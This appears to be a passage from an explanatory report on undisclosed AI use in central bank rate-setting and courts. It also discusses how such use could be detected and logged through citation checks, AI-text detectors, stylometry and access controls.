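Suppose a committee of nine meets to decide whether to keep its interest rate at 4%. In the preceding weeks, staff collect data, forecast inflation and unemployment, and write briefings. Each member reads these, perhaps talks to an adviser, and forms a view. The members then discuss the decision and vote. The bank publishes a short statement almost immediately, minutes some weeks later and, in some countries, a transcript after several years. AI could enter at any of these stages, but the evidence is very uneven:

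| Stage | Evidence of AI use | What the public can see at the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Staff forecasts and briefings | Plenty, from many central banks | The briefings, after about five years |
| Members' own preparation | Very little | Nothing, unless a member mentions it |
| Discussion and vote | None; several central banks deny it | Votes right after the meeting, in the statement; who argued what after about five years |
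| Minutes and transcripts | Some banks are building or using tools | The finished text |
| Speeches | One central bank president checks his with AI | The finished speech |

### What staff use

The broadest figures come from a committee of central bank statisticians at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. It surveyed central banks in 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% used generative AI, particularly to write text and code, and that some were developing tools for meeting transcripts. Most projects were still pilots. Respondents expected AI to matter less for monetary policy than for cyber security, statistics or research. Use has probably grown a good deal in the two years since.

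The SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) reports on a survey of 33 institutions in the Asia-Pacific region, 19 of which replied. Seventeen said they used AI, and nine said their monetary policy department did. Eighteen reported using it for economic analysis, forecasting or policy analysis, one more than said they used AI at all, so at least one must have interpreted the two questions differently. The survey counted decision trees and other methods much older than ChatGPT as AI, but 15 institutions reported using language models, at least experimentally. One said it had benefited from using AI to summarise documents, including meeting minutes.

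Both surveys put their questions to institutions, so they provide no figure for how many rate-setters use a chatbot themselves.

The staff tools mostly turn text into numbers. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 countries' finance ministers and central bank governors, describes one that finds social media messages about prices and classifies each as pointing to higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The daily balance is used to measure what people expect. Committee members may see the result only as one line on a chart. The BIS also retrained language models on thousands of central bank speeches and papers, which raised their accuracy on monetary terms from roughly 50–60% to about 90%. With that error rate, a tool can still measure the average tone of a thousand articles, but relying on it to interpret a single speech is risky.

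*Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues (March 2026), describes what particular central banks have tried. Romania's central bank measures the tone of financial news with ChatGPT and a more specialised model, and the Philippine central bank found that indicators built from domestic news could improve its inflation forecasts. The Bank of Italy tested AI summaries and found that better-educated readers, and those who knew its economic bulletin well, tended to prefer summaries written by people. This is mildly reassuring because rate-setters are expert readers, but a reader who dislikes an AI summary may still not notice what it left out.

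Some of this work is getting closer to the rate decision. In *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally*, a Federal Reserve note, Vilán (2026) uses language models to assess monetary policy as well as the economic data behind it. Outsiders can learn from papers that central banks publish that a tool exists, but usually not whether it affected a particular decision. Public registers of government AI have the same limitation, which is their main weakness.

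### What rate-setters say about their own use

Nobody appears to have documented undisclosed AI use in a rate decision, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The court cases came to light because judges' rulings contained citations and quotations that the losing side could check. A rate decision has no losing side and hardly any citations.

Several central banks have said that they do not use AI in rate decisions. Elvira Nabiullina, head of the Bank of Russia, said in April 2026 that the bank uses AI for routine work and data analysis but not in discussing or deciding monetary policy, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia uses AI technologies for analysis*. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, has said, "we are not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy", as quoted by Crypto News Navigator. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has said much the same,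 according to GenZ News' *Fed's Cook says the central bank is using AI in all these ways*, a summary of a MarketWatch report.

These statements are believable as descriptions of official procedure, but a governor can vouch only for what she knows, and whether they are true depends on where "setting" policy begins. Bullock's bank uses a language-processing model to extract signals about prices and wages from the records of its business liaison programme. If those signals raise the wage forecast and the committee then raises rates, AI has influenced the decision without anyone using it to set policy. Writing about central banks generally, Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that the more a system influences which risks a bank considers relevant, the less reassuring it is that people still make the final decision.

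Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, expects AI's influence to grow. In October 2026 he said AI would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). That month Cockburn (2026), in *Is a robot running the Fed?*, described Warsh's faith in AI as "messianic". In November Warsh said that "humans must be the deciders", as Stan (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*. His two positions are compatible, because even with a perfect forecast the committee would have to decide how much unemployment to accept in return for lower inflation, although members who trusted the forecast completely would have less to argue about.

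Only two rate-setters seem to have said anything specific about their own use of AI. Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, said of the bank's restrictions, "They won't even let me use it to clean up my email." American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails* reports that he considers the security measures necessary, though they can leave the bank with slightly outdated technology. Research on shadow IT suggests that people in this situation turn to unofficial tools, but there is no sign that Waller has.

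Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, uses AI to check how his speeches will come across and whether they strike the right balance between hawkish (favouring higher rates) and dovish (favouring lower ones), according to Reuters' *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025). Some investment banks have built language models to search such speeches for hints about future decisions, so Nagel is partly using one model to predict what other models will find in his speeches. He volunteered this in public while arguing for more use of AI in central banking, but a rate-setter may find it harder to disclose that a model had helped to choose the rate.

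### Simulated committees

Researchers have shown that a committee member could use AI for far more than editing. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated a Federal Reserve meeting in five stages, with AI agents playing the real members. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents economic indicators and the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's collection of reports on regional conditions, and had them debate the options and vote. The best version correctly predicted the rate decision 93.75% of the time for meetings in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings.

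That score is impressive, but less so than it sounds, because the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged at nine of those 16 meetings. Always predicting no change would have scored 56%. The language model's training data may also have included reports of some of the outcomes. Even an accurate simulation of a committee's decisions doesn't show which decisions the committee should make.

There is no evidence that any rate-setter has used a simulation like this. But a rate-setter could run one the evening before a meeting to see which argument might persuade a sceptical colleague. This would give her an advantage her colleagues didn't know about, though they could still judge the argument itself. It would be stranger if she asked the agent playing her how to vote. That agent would probably be imitating her past opinions, so she would be deferring to them when the economy might have changed.

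### A dissent based on a model's scenario

Suppose eight of the nine members vote to keep the rate at 4% and one votes to cut it to 3.75%. In her published dissent, she writes that without a cut, unemployment will rise from 4.5% to 5.5% within a year. She got the 5.5% figure from a scenario she had a chatbot produce at home. It seemed plausible to her, and she told nobody where it came from. She didn't notice that the scenario assumed a 10% fall in house prices.

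If a rate committee member uses a chatbot's scenario without disclosing it, her colleagues can still ask why she expects unemployment to rise so fast. She can only repeat the chatbot's explanation, or ask it again and perhaps get a different answer. If a staff economist had produced the scenario, her colleagues could also ask him to rerun it with stable house prices. They can't object to the chatbot's house price assumption because they don't know about it.

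Someone who reads the transcript five years later won't find an explanation for the 5.5% either, even in the staff forecasts released with it. If unemployment did reach that level, a historian might credit her with unusual foresight.

She can reasonably say in her defence that she cast the vote herself, took an unpopular position in public and will have to answer questions about it at the next legislative hearing. The chatbot also did not change the outcome, since the other eight outvoted her. But its use was still material because her stated reasons came from its scenario, and investors read dissents for clues about future cuts. When a legislator asks her where the 5.5% came from, she can admit that it came from the chatbot or make up an explanation. She still faces consequences, since she can lose her seat over the dissent, but accountability in the sense of explaining the decision has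 largely failed.

The problem would be worse if a second member had consulted the same model and also dissented. The two warnings would appear independent to the committee, but correlated votes provide less information than independent ones.

She could have avoided most of this by circulating the scenario before the meeting, with the prompt and a list of its assumptions. A colleague might then have questioned the house prices. The bank could have filed the scenario with the other briefing papers and kept it confidential for as long as the transcript, so sharing it with colleagues would not have exposed the committee's discussion to the public any sooner.

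### What the proposed rules would cover

A BIS task force from seven central banks in the Americas, including the Federal Reserve, proposed ten actions in *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025). It recommended that central banks set up an interdisciplinary AI committee, define principles for responsible use and adopt a framework for assessing projects. It also recommended that they keep an inventory of AI tools, identify who uses or is affected by them, and assess the risks. The other four actions are monitoring, reporting incidents to the committee, training staff and reviewing the framework regularly.

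None of the ten actions mentions rate-setting committee members or calls for publishing anything about a particular decision. Elsewhere, the report lists labelling work that uses generative AI as an example of a control. This would have covered the dissent if the bank applied the rule to members as well as staff. The report's conclusions also recommend explaining AI decision-making processes to external audiences, but only in general terms.

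The task force describes accountability as users knowing and following the bank's internal rules on AI. By that standard, the dissenting member did nothing wrong unless a rule forbade her from using the chatbot. But her colleagues and the legislature would still be unable to question the scenario. This definition makes sense for managing staff, but a rate-setter also has to answer to people outside the bank.

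Mustacchi's proposal would help them more. When AI plays a material role in an analysis, she thinks the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. She does not ask for every output to be public. The proposal would work well for staff forecasts, which several people already handle. It would work for a member's private chat with an AI only if the member handed it over.

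*AI and Central Banks*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) lawyers Liu, Gullo and Bechara, says central banks should be able to explain in plain terms how they used an AI system and how far its output influenced their decisions. It also suggests that some members of decision-making bodies should have expertise in AI, and that audit committees should monitor its use. The degree of influence may be the hardest part to explain, because few people can say how much of an opinion came from one source. The dissenting member could judge the chatbot's influence fairly well if she had written down her own unemployment forecast before consulting it.

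### Legal immunity

The law in many countries protects central bank officials from being sued personally for what they do in good faith, so that they can make difficult judgements without fear of a lawsuit. Three IMF lawyers, Marianne Bechara, Alessandro Gullo and Federica Giordano, argue that officials who rely on AI without meaningful oversight may strain these protections, according to Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks*. An official who passes on a model's answer without reading it has not exercised the judgement that the protections are meant to cover.

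An official can be careless and still act in good faith. If the central bank had approved the tool and she honestly believed its answer, a court might well uphold her immunity, depending on how the country's law treats negligence. An official who used a banned chatbot and lied about it would have a much weaker claim to immunity.

Rate-setters probably have little to fear from such lawsuits. A rate rise costs millions of borrowers money, but none of them could easily prove that a chatbot caused their loss. The risk is greater in banking supervision, which many central banks also handle. The harm to a commercial bank that loses its licence is large and obvious, and the bank can usually afford lawyers, who would ask what the official checked before accepting an AI system's risk assessment. A supervisor therefore has a selfish reason to keep a record of her AI use, while the dissenting rate-setter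 has almost none.

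## Finding and checking AI use that nobody declared

The rate-setter who took her unemployment figure from a chatbot left traces only in the wording of her dissent, the records of her phone and chatbot account, and her memory. An investigator would have to start from one of these, and each can prove something different.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking citations | A source is false or misdescribed | Who introduced the error, and with what tool |
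| AI-text detector | The wording resembles a model's | Whether a model wrote this text or affected the decision |
| Comparison with earlier writing | A passage is unlike the author's usual style | Whether a model, a clerk or a lawyer wrote it |
| Network log | A device contacted an AI service at a certain time | What the user asked, and why |
| Account log | The prompts and answers in that account | Other accounts, and how far the user relied on the answers |
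| Questioning | What the person knows and will admit | Use by staff that the person never heard about |

### Checking citations

A fake citation is the strongest evidence that something went wrong, and the easiest to find. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error: the case does not exist, the reference leads to a different case from the one named, the page number is wrong, the quotation is inexact, or the case is real but cited for something it did not decide. Software can catch the first two by looking the case up in a database. Catching the other three requires the text of the opinion, and the last often requires a lawyer's judgement too.

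Even when a ruling cites a case that does not exist, that doesn't prove the judge used AI. Ars Technica's *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* discusses a Georgia divorce dispute in which the trial court unwittingly adopted bogus citations from an order that a lawyer had drafted for it. Busy judges often ask lawyers for such drafts. An investigator should therefore compare the ruling with the lawyers' papers before asking whether the judge's chambers used AI.

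Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of people whom courts have sanctioned for AI errors. It had passed 1,200 cases by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Ten cases had recently come from ten different courts on a single day. The tally contains little information about judges, because they seldom sanction themselves.

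### How detectors work on legal text

An AI-text detector is usually a model trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell them apart. Pangram, a commercial detector that several recent studies use, splits a document into sections, classifies each one and reports the fraction of the text it classes as AI-generated. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document counts as AI-written. *IdeaLens* (2026), for example, used 80,000 human-written documents to set thresholds that would misclassify 1% of similar human writing as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also misclassifies more human writing.

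Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from US federal civil cases. They drew 200 at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram found any sign of AI text in it. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then grew every year, from 1% of the 2023 complaints to 3.5% the next year, 10.5% the year after that and 18% in early 2026. Because each year's sample is only 200 complaints, the share for early 2026 could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The archive they used also underrepresents complaints from people without lawyers, who may use AI more.

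Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the evidence for Pangram's accuracy comes from one working paper, which did not test it on legal text. The objection is fair for missed AI text, because Shah and Levy had no complaints that they knew were AI-written. It is weaker for false alarms, because the 800 old complaints did test Pangram on legal text. But lawyers who read AI prose every day may start to write like it, and complaints from 2019 can't show how often Pangram would wrongly flag their writing.

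Stanford researchers found that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on how they configured it. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which give a detector fewer clues. Commercial detectors may also have had no legal documents in their training data.

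To choose settings, the researchers needed filings that they knew involved AI, so they took cases with fabricated citations from Charlotin's database. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. By this measure, more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar share for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt collection cases. The true share could be higher, because people who file fake citations are unusually careless, and a lawyer who edits a model's draft thoroughly may produce a filing that doesn't much resemble theirs.

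*The New Pro Se* (2026) used a simpler measure, combining how much a complaint's sentences vary in length, how many typical AI words it contains and how varied its vocabulary is. It found a net rise of 9.8% in flagged complaints after AI tools arrived, or 13.9% among complaints that did not use a standard form. It treats the measure as a proxy, not as proof that any particular person used AI. All three studies tested documents written by the parties and found a clear rise in signs of AI drafting. Their figures needn't match, because they use different measures and two cover federal courts while the Stanford study covers state courts.

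In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked more directly at officials' writing by running Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. Scores were near zero for all ten sources in 2021. By 2026, four of them showed a statistically significant signal, and the average AI share was about 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones. Documents about AI from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no signal, although some agencies were by then planning to draft rules with AI. This is weak evidence that agencies write unaided, because the sample had only 86 such documents from 2026 and ended in April.

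Pangram partly funded that study and gave Shah and Levy access to its detector. Atkinson and O'Bryan still warn against confident claims about single documents, and recommend reporting trends and looking for other evidence. One advantage of using a detector this way is that a journalist can run it on published text without the agency's permission.

### What a flag on one opinion is worth

Suppose a newspaper runs a detector on 10,000 judicial opinions, 200 of which (2%) contain AI text. If the detector catches 90% of these, it correctly flags 180. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 800, it also flags about 12 of the 9,800 opinions without any AI text, so about 94% of the flagged opinions contain AI text. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, it wrongly flags 98 opinions, and that share falls to about 65%.

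The general formula is:

chance that a flag is right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of documents containing AI text, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If 18% of documents contained AI text, a flag would be correct about 95% of the time, even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100. A detector's flags can therefore be reliable for complaints but much less so for opinions, only because fewer opinions contain AI text.

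The false-alarm rate of 1 in 800 comes from complaints and may not hold for judges' prose. It is also based on a single false alarm, so the true rate for complaints could plausibly be as high as 1 in 140. At that rate, a flag in the newspaper's example would be right 72% of the time. The false-alarm rate might be higher still for long opinions. If each window of text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and one flagged window is enough to flag the document, an opinion with 40 windows has about a 4% chance of a false flag.

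Repeated flags from an AI detector don't necessarily show that a judge used AI. If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 unaided opinions and its errors are independent, a judge who writes 100 opinions unaided has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, so a judge whose style resembles a model's may collect a dozen, and readers would take the repetition as confirmation. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), a review of the research, reports high false-alarm rates for people who are not native speakers of English. Running the same detector on the judge's opinions from before 2023 would be an obvious precaution. Even then, a detector's score alone is not enough to accuse a judge by name.

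Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram's latest version caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when it received text extracted from PDF files. Court judgments contain less notation than proofs, so they should convert better, but courts mostly publish PDFs too. Scanning software can also insert symbols that AI models often use into text that a person wrote. A tester should therefore check whether the file format changes the score. Writers who want to avoid detection can paraphrase, or replace a few letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. According to KQED, the Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder as companies train models to mimic human writing.

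Even an accurate detector of AI prose would not show whether AI influenced the decision, which is what matters for most purposes of accountability. It might flag a judge who decided a case alone and had a model polish the prose, but it would miss the nurse's panel, which read an AI summary and wrote its own reasons. *IdeaLens* tries to detect AI-generated ideas as well as AI prose, partly by scoring an outline of the text. That could catch a writer who rewords a model's argument, but it could also flag a judge who arrived at a common argument without help.

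In the Texas voter fraud case that Bot Mutiny describes, some of the defence filings already carried a notice about AI. The government's Pangram results could add little to those notices, and they could not show whether the arguments were good.

### Comparing a ruling with the author's earlier work

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, starts from the assumption that each person has fairly stable habits of language. Common words such as "of" and "which" are often the most revealing, because writers hardly notice how often they use them. A standard measure called Burrows's Delta compares two texts on many such words. For each word, the analyst calculates how many standard deviations its frequency in each text is above or below the average, then takes the difference between the two results. Delta is the mean of these differences, ignoring their signs. If a judge usually uses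 "which" one standard deviation more than average and a new opinion uses it one standard deviation less, the difference for that word is two.

Judges seem to have recognisable styles, even though clerks often write their first drafts. Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025) describes software that identifies the likely writers of unsigned US Supreme Court opinions. Avraham, one of the researchers, worries that justices will respond by using AI to disguise their writing, and expects something "like an arms race".

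An opinion with an unusual Delta might have been written by a model, but it might equally have been written by a new clerk or taken from a barrister's submissions, as 94% of one English judgment was. Comparing paragraphs within a single opinion is more useful, because if twelve differ sharply from the rest, an investigator knows which ones to ask about. Mikros cites studies in which models' imitations of authors could still be distinguished from the authors' own writing, but the models tested are now well out of date.

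A party who wanted to use either kind of analysis in a US federal court would have to show that it was reliable. Judges consider whether experts have tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether specialists generally accept it. Without a tested error rate for judicial opinions, a detector's score would probably not meet this standard. The judges deciding whether to admit it might also have a personal interest in the outcome.

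### Computer records and questions

A court's network can record that a clerk's computer contacted ChatGPT at 10.40 on Tuesday evening, but usually not what she typed, because the connection is encrypted. If the model is inside a legal database that she uses all day, the network records don't help much in distinguishing her AI use from her other work there. The time alone can still be valuable, for instance to a judge like Xavier Rodriguez, who needed to show that he had tested an AI system only after issuing his ruling.

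The log of an AI account is far more informative because it can contain the prompts and the answers. An investigator could use the method in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), which compares each person's submitted text with what the chatbot wrote in that person's own conversation. It measures short phrases, long copied passages and reordered text separately, and takes the highest of the three as the overlap score, from 0 for no meaningful overlap to nearly 1 for a straight copy. A formal style doesn't cause a false alarm, because the text is compared with one conversation and not with AI writing in general. But a judge who pasted in her own draft for proofreading would score close to 1, so the investigator must read the prompts as well. The method would also miss someone who adopted the chatbot's conclusion in her own words, because her score would be close to 0.

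Only questioning can establish what a person did with an AI tool's answer. In letters responding to Senator Grassley's questions, two federal judges said which AI tools an intern and a law clerk had used. Above the Law's *Judges Admit The Obvious, Concede AI Used For Hallucinated Opinions* jokes that the public learned "exactly what we knew all along", but says it would be unfair to dismiss the inquiry as a waste of time. The letters confirmed what had only been suspected, and the appeals court later relied on one of them.

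People also give false answers. Mealey's (2026) reports that a lawyer in Georgia told a federal court that he hadn't used AI, then argued that he hadn't realised which cases the court was asking about. The judge called this "disingenuous" and fined him $8,000. An oath makes lying riskier, but it doesn't help when the person answering doesn't know the truth, such as a judge whose clerk never mentioned using a chatbot. Investigators should question the staff too, and ask about tasks ("who wrote this summary, and from what?") before asking about AI.

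Parties can rarely question a judge or an official, so someone else has to. In the US federal courts, a committee of judges investigating a colleague for misconduct can issue subpoenas. That power suits a serious accusation, but it is far out of proportion to checking whether a summary left something out.

### What a useful log contains

A body can avoid most of this investigation by recording AI use as it happens. For the summary in the nurse's case, the log would need the employee's name, the time, the exact version of the model, the prompt, a reference to the file she supplied and the four-page output. It would also briefly note who checked the summary, who received it and whether they also read the file.

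Software should record everything except the note. An approved tool can do this automatically, as Brazil's courts require, while a form that staff fill in afterwards depends on their memory and honesty. Recording every spelling correction would make the important entries hard to find, so users could choose a task from a short list, and the tool could keep full text only for tasks such as summarising evidence or drafting reasons. Some people would choose "spelling" to avoid scrutiny, but an inspector could catch that by checking a few of those entries.

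The body should keep the log for at least as long as someone can challenge the decision. For the nurse, that means until her last appeal is over. For a rate-setting committee, the natural period is the one that already applies to its transcripts. After that, the body could delete the prompts and outputs and keep one line about each use, which is enough for statistics and contains few secrets.

Nobody should be able to edit the record of their own AI use. But judges' logs should stay within the judiciary, because the government is a party to many cases and shouldn't hold the questions judges ask an AI about them. A court could still get some of the benefits of an outside keeper by using a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if even one letter of the file changes. On the day of the decision, the court would send the code to an outside body, which couldn't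 use it to read the log. If someone opened the log two years later, anyone could recalculate the code and compare it with the original to check that nobody had altered the log since. The code wouldn't show that the log was complete.

### Who may open it

The least intrusive arrangement is a confidential log of AI use that nobody reads unless a serious complaint arises. It preserves the evidence and does little to discourage candour. But people affected by a decision have no reason to complain about an AI summary they don't know exists, so most logs would never be read.

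Under sampled review, an inspector regularly reads the logs of a few randomly chosen decisions. If the inspector reviews 5% of decisions, an official who lets a model decide 20 cases in a year has a 64% chance that at least one will be reviewed. An official who does it once has a 5% chance. Sampling is therefore good at finding habits, such as panels often reading summaries instead of files, and the inspector can publish such a finding without identifying a case. It rarely helps a particular nurse unless the inspector must tell her about a mistake that could have changed the result.

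Regulators and central banks could have their existing audit offices check for undeclared AI use. Checking judges is more delicate, because an inspector who may ask why a judge asked an AI for counterarguments to the government's case has some influence over that judge, even if the inspector never uses it. A serving or retired judge from another court would be a safer choice, with authority to examine only how judges used AI and no power to comment on the outcome.

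A sealed record serves the individual better. The body would seal the log with the rest of the case file, and the appeal court could open it. A judge could then read the log in private and decide what the parties may see, as courts already do with disputed documents. That judge shouldn't also hear the appeal, because a colleague's passing doubts might sway the decision. For example, the judge could release the summary, because the nurse never had a chance to answer it, and withhold a prompt in which a panel member wondered whether she was lying.

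US courts have begun to consider whether to order people to hand over AI prompts. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a plaintiff to produce the prompts its expert witness had used to prepare her report, reasoning that they were part of her method. The order was on hold while the plaintiff objected. The judge's reasoning fits an AI summary of evidence fairly well, but it fits a judge's private questions to an AI less well, because an expert, unlike a judge, testifies so that the other side can examine her method.

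The nurse would still need to know whether the sealed record contained any AI use. If the regulator sealed a record only when it had used AI, the record's existence would disclose that use. She would learn nothing if it sealed a record in every case, even an empty one, and might appeal on a guess. An independent reader could deal with this by opening the record in every appeal and reporting only uses that meet a fixed test, such as a summary that replaced the original evidence. That would cost money, though less than reopening cases years later.

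### Candour, secrets and private phones

A judge who asks a model "what is the weakest part of my reasoning?" is using it well. If she thinks an inspector will read the question, she may stop asking it, or ask it on her own phone. It is hard to say how many judges would react this way, but a log of AI use may contain more of what matters if only a few people can open it, and only for stated reasons.

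Keeping logs also creates a danger of leaks. A central bank's log might contain next week's rate proposal, and a court's might contain a draft judgment in a merger worth billions. Storing references to confidential files instead of copies, and deleting entries on schedule, would limit the damage from a leak. The system should also record everyone who opens the log, including the inspector.

None of this detects chatbot use on a private phone. For each important decision, a body could require its members either to sign a statement that they used no AI outside the approved tool or to attach the conversation. Most people would probably tell the truth, and a false statement would be a clear breach, unlike silence. If there were concrete signs of a lie, such as a fact that appears nowhere in the file, an inspector could ask the member to export their chatbot history. Searching phones without such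 signs would expose much of members' private lives and could easily miss the AI use, since a member could have used a relative's account.

A supervisor can also ask the employee who prepared a summary to explain it, and someone who never opened the file will struggle after two or three questions. This is ordinary management, and it works whatever tool the employee used and wherever they used it. Questioning a judge this way would be far harder to justify, and the judge's clerk may be the only person able to notice undeclared AI use.
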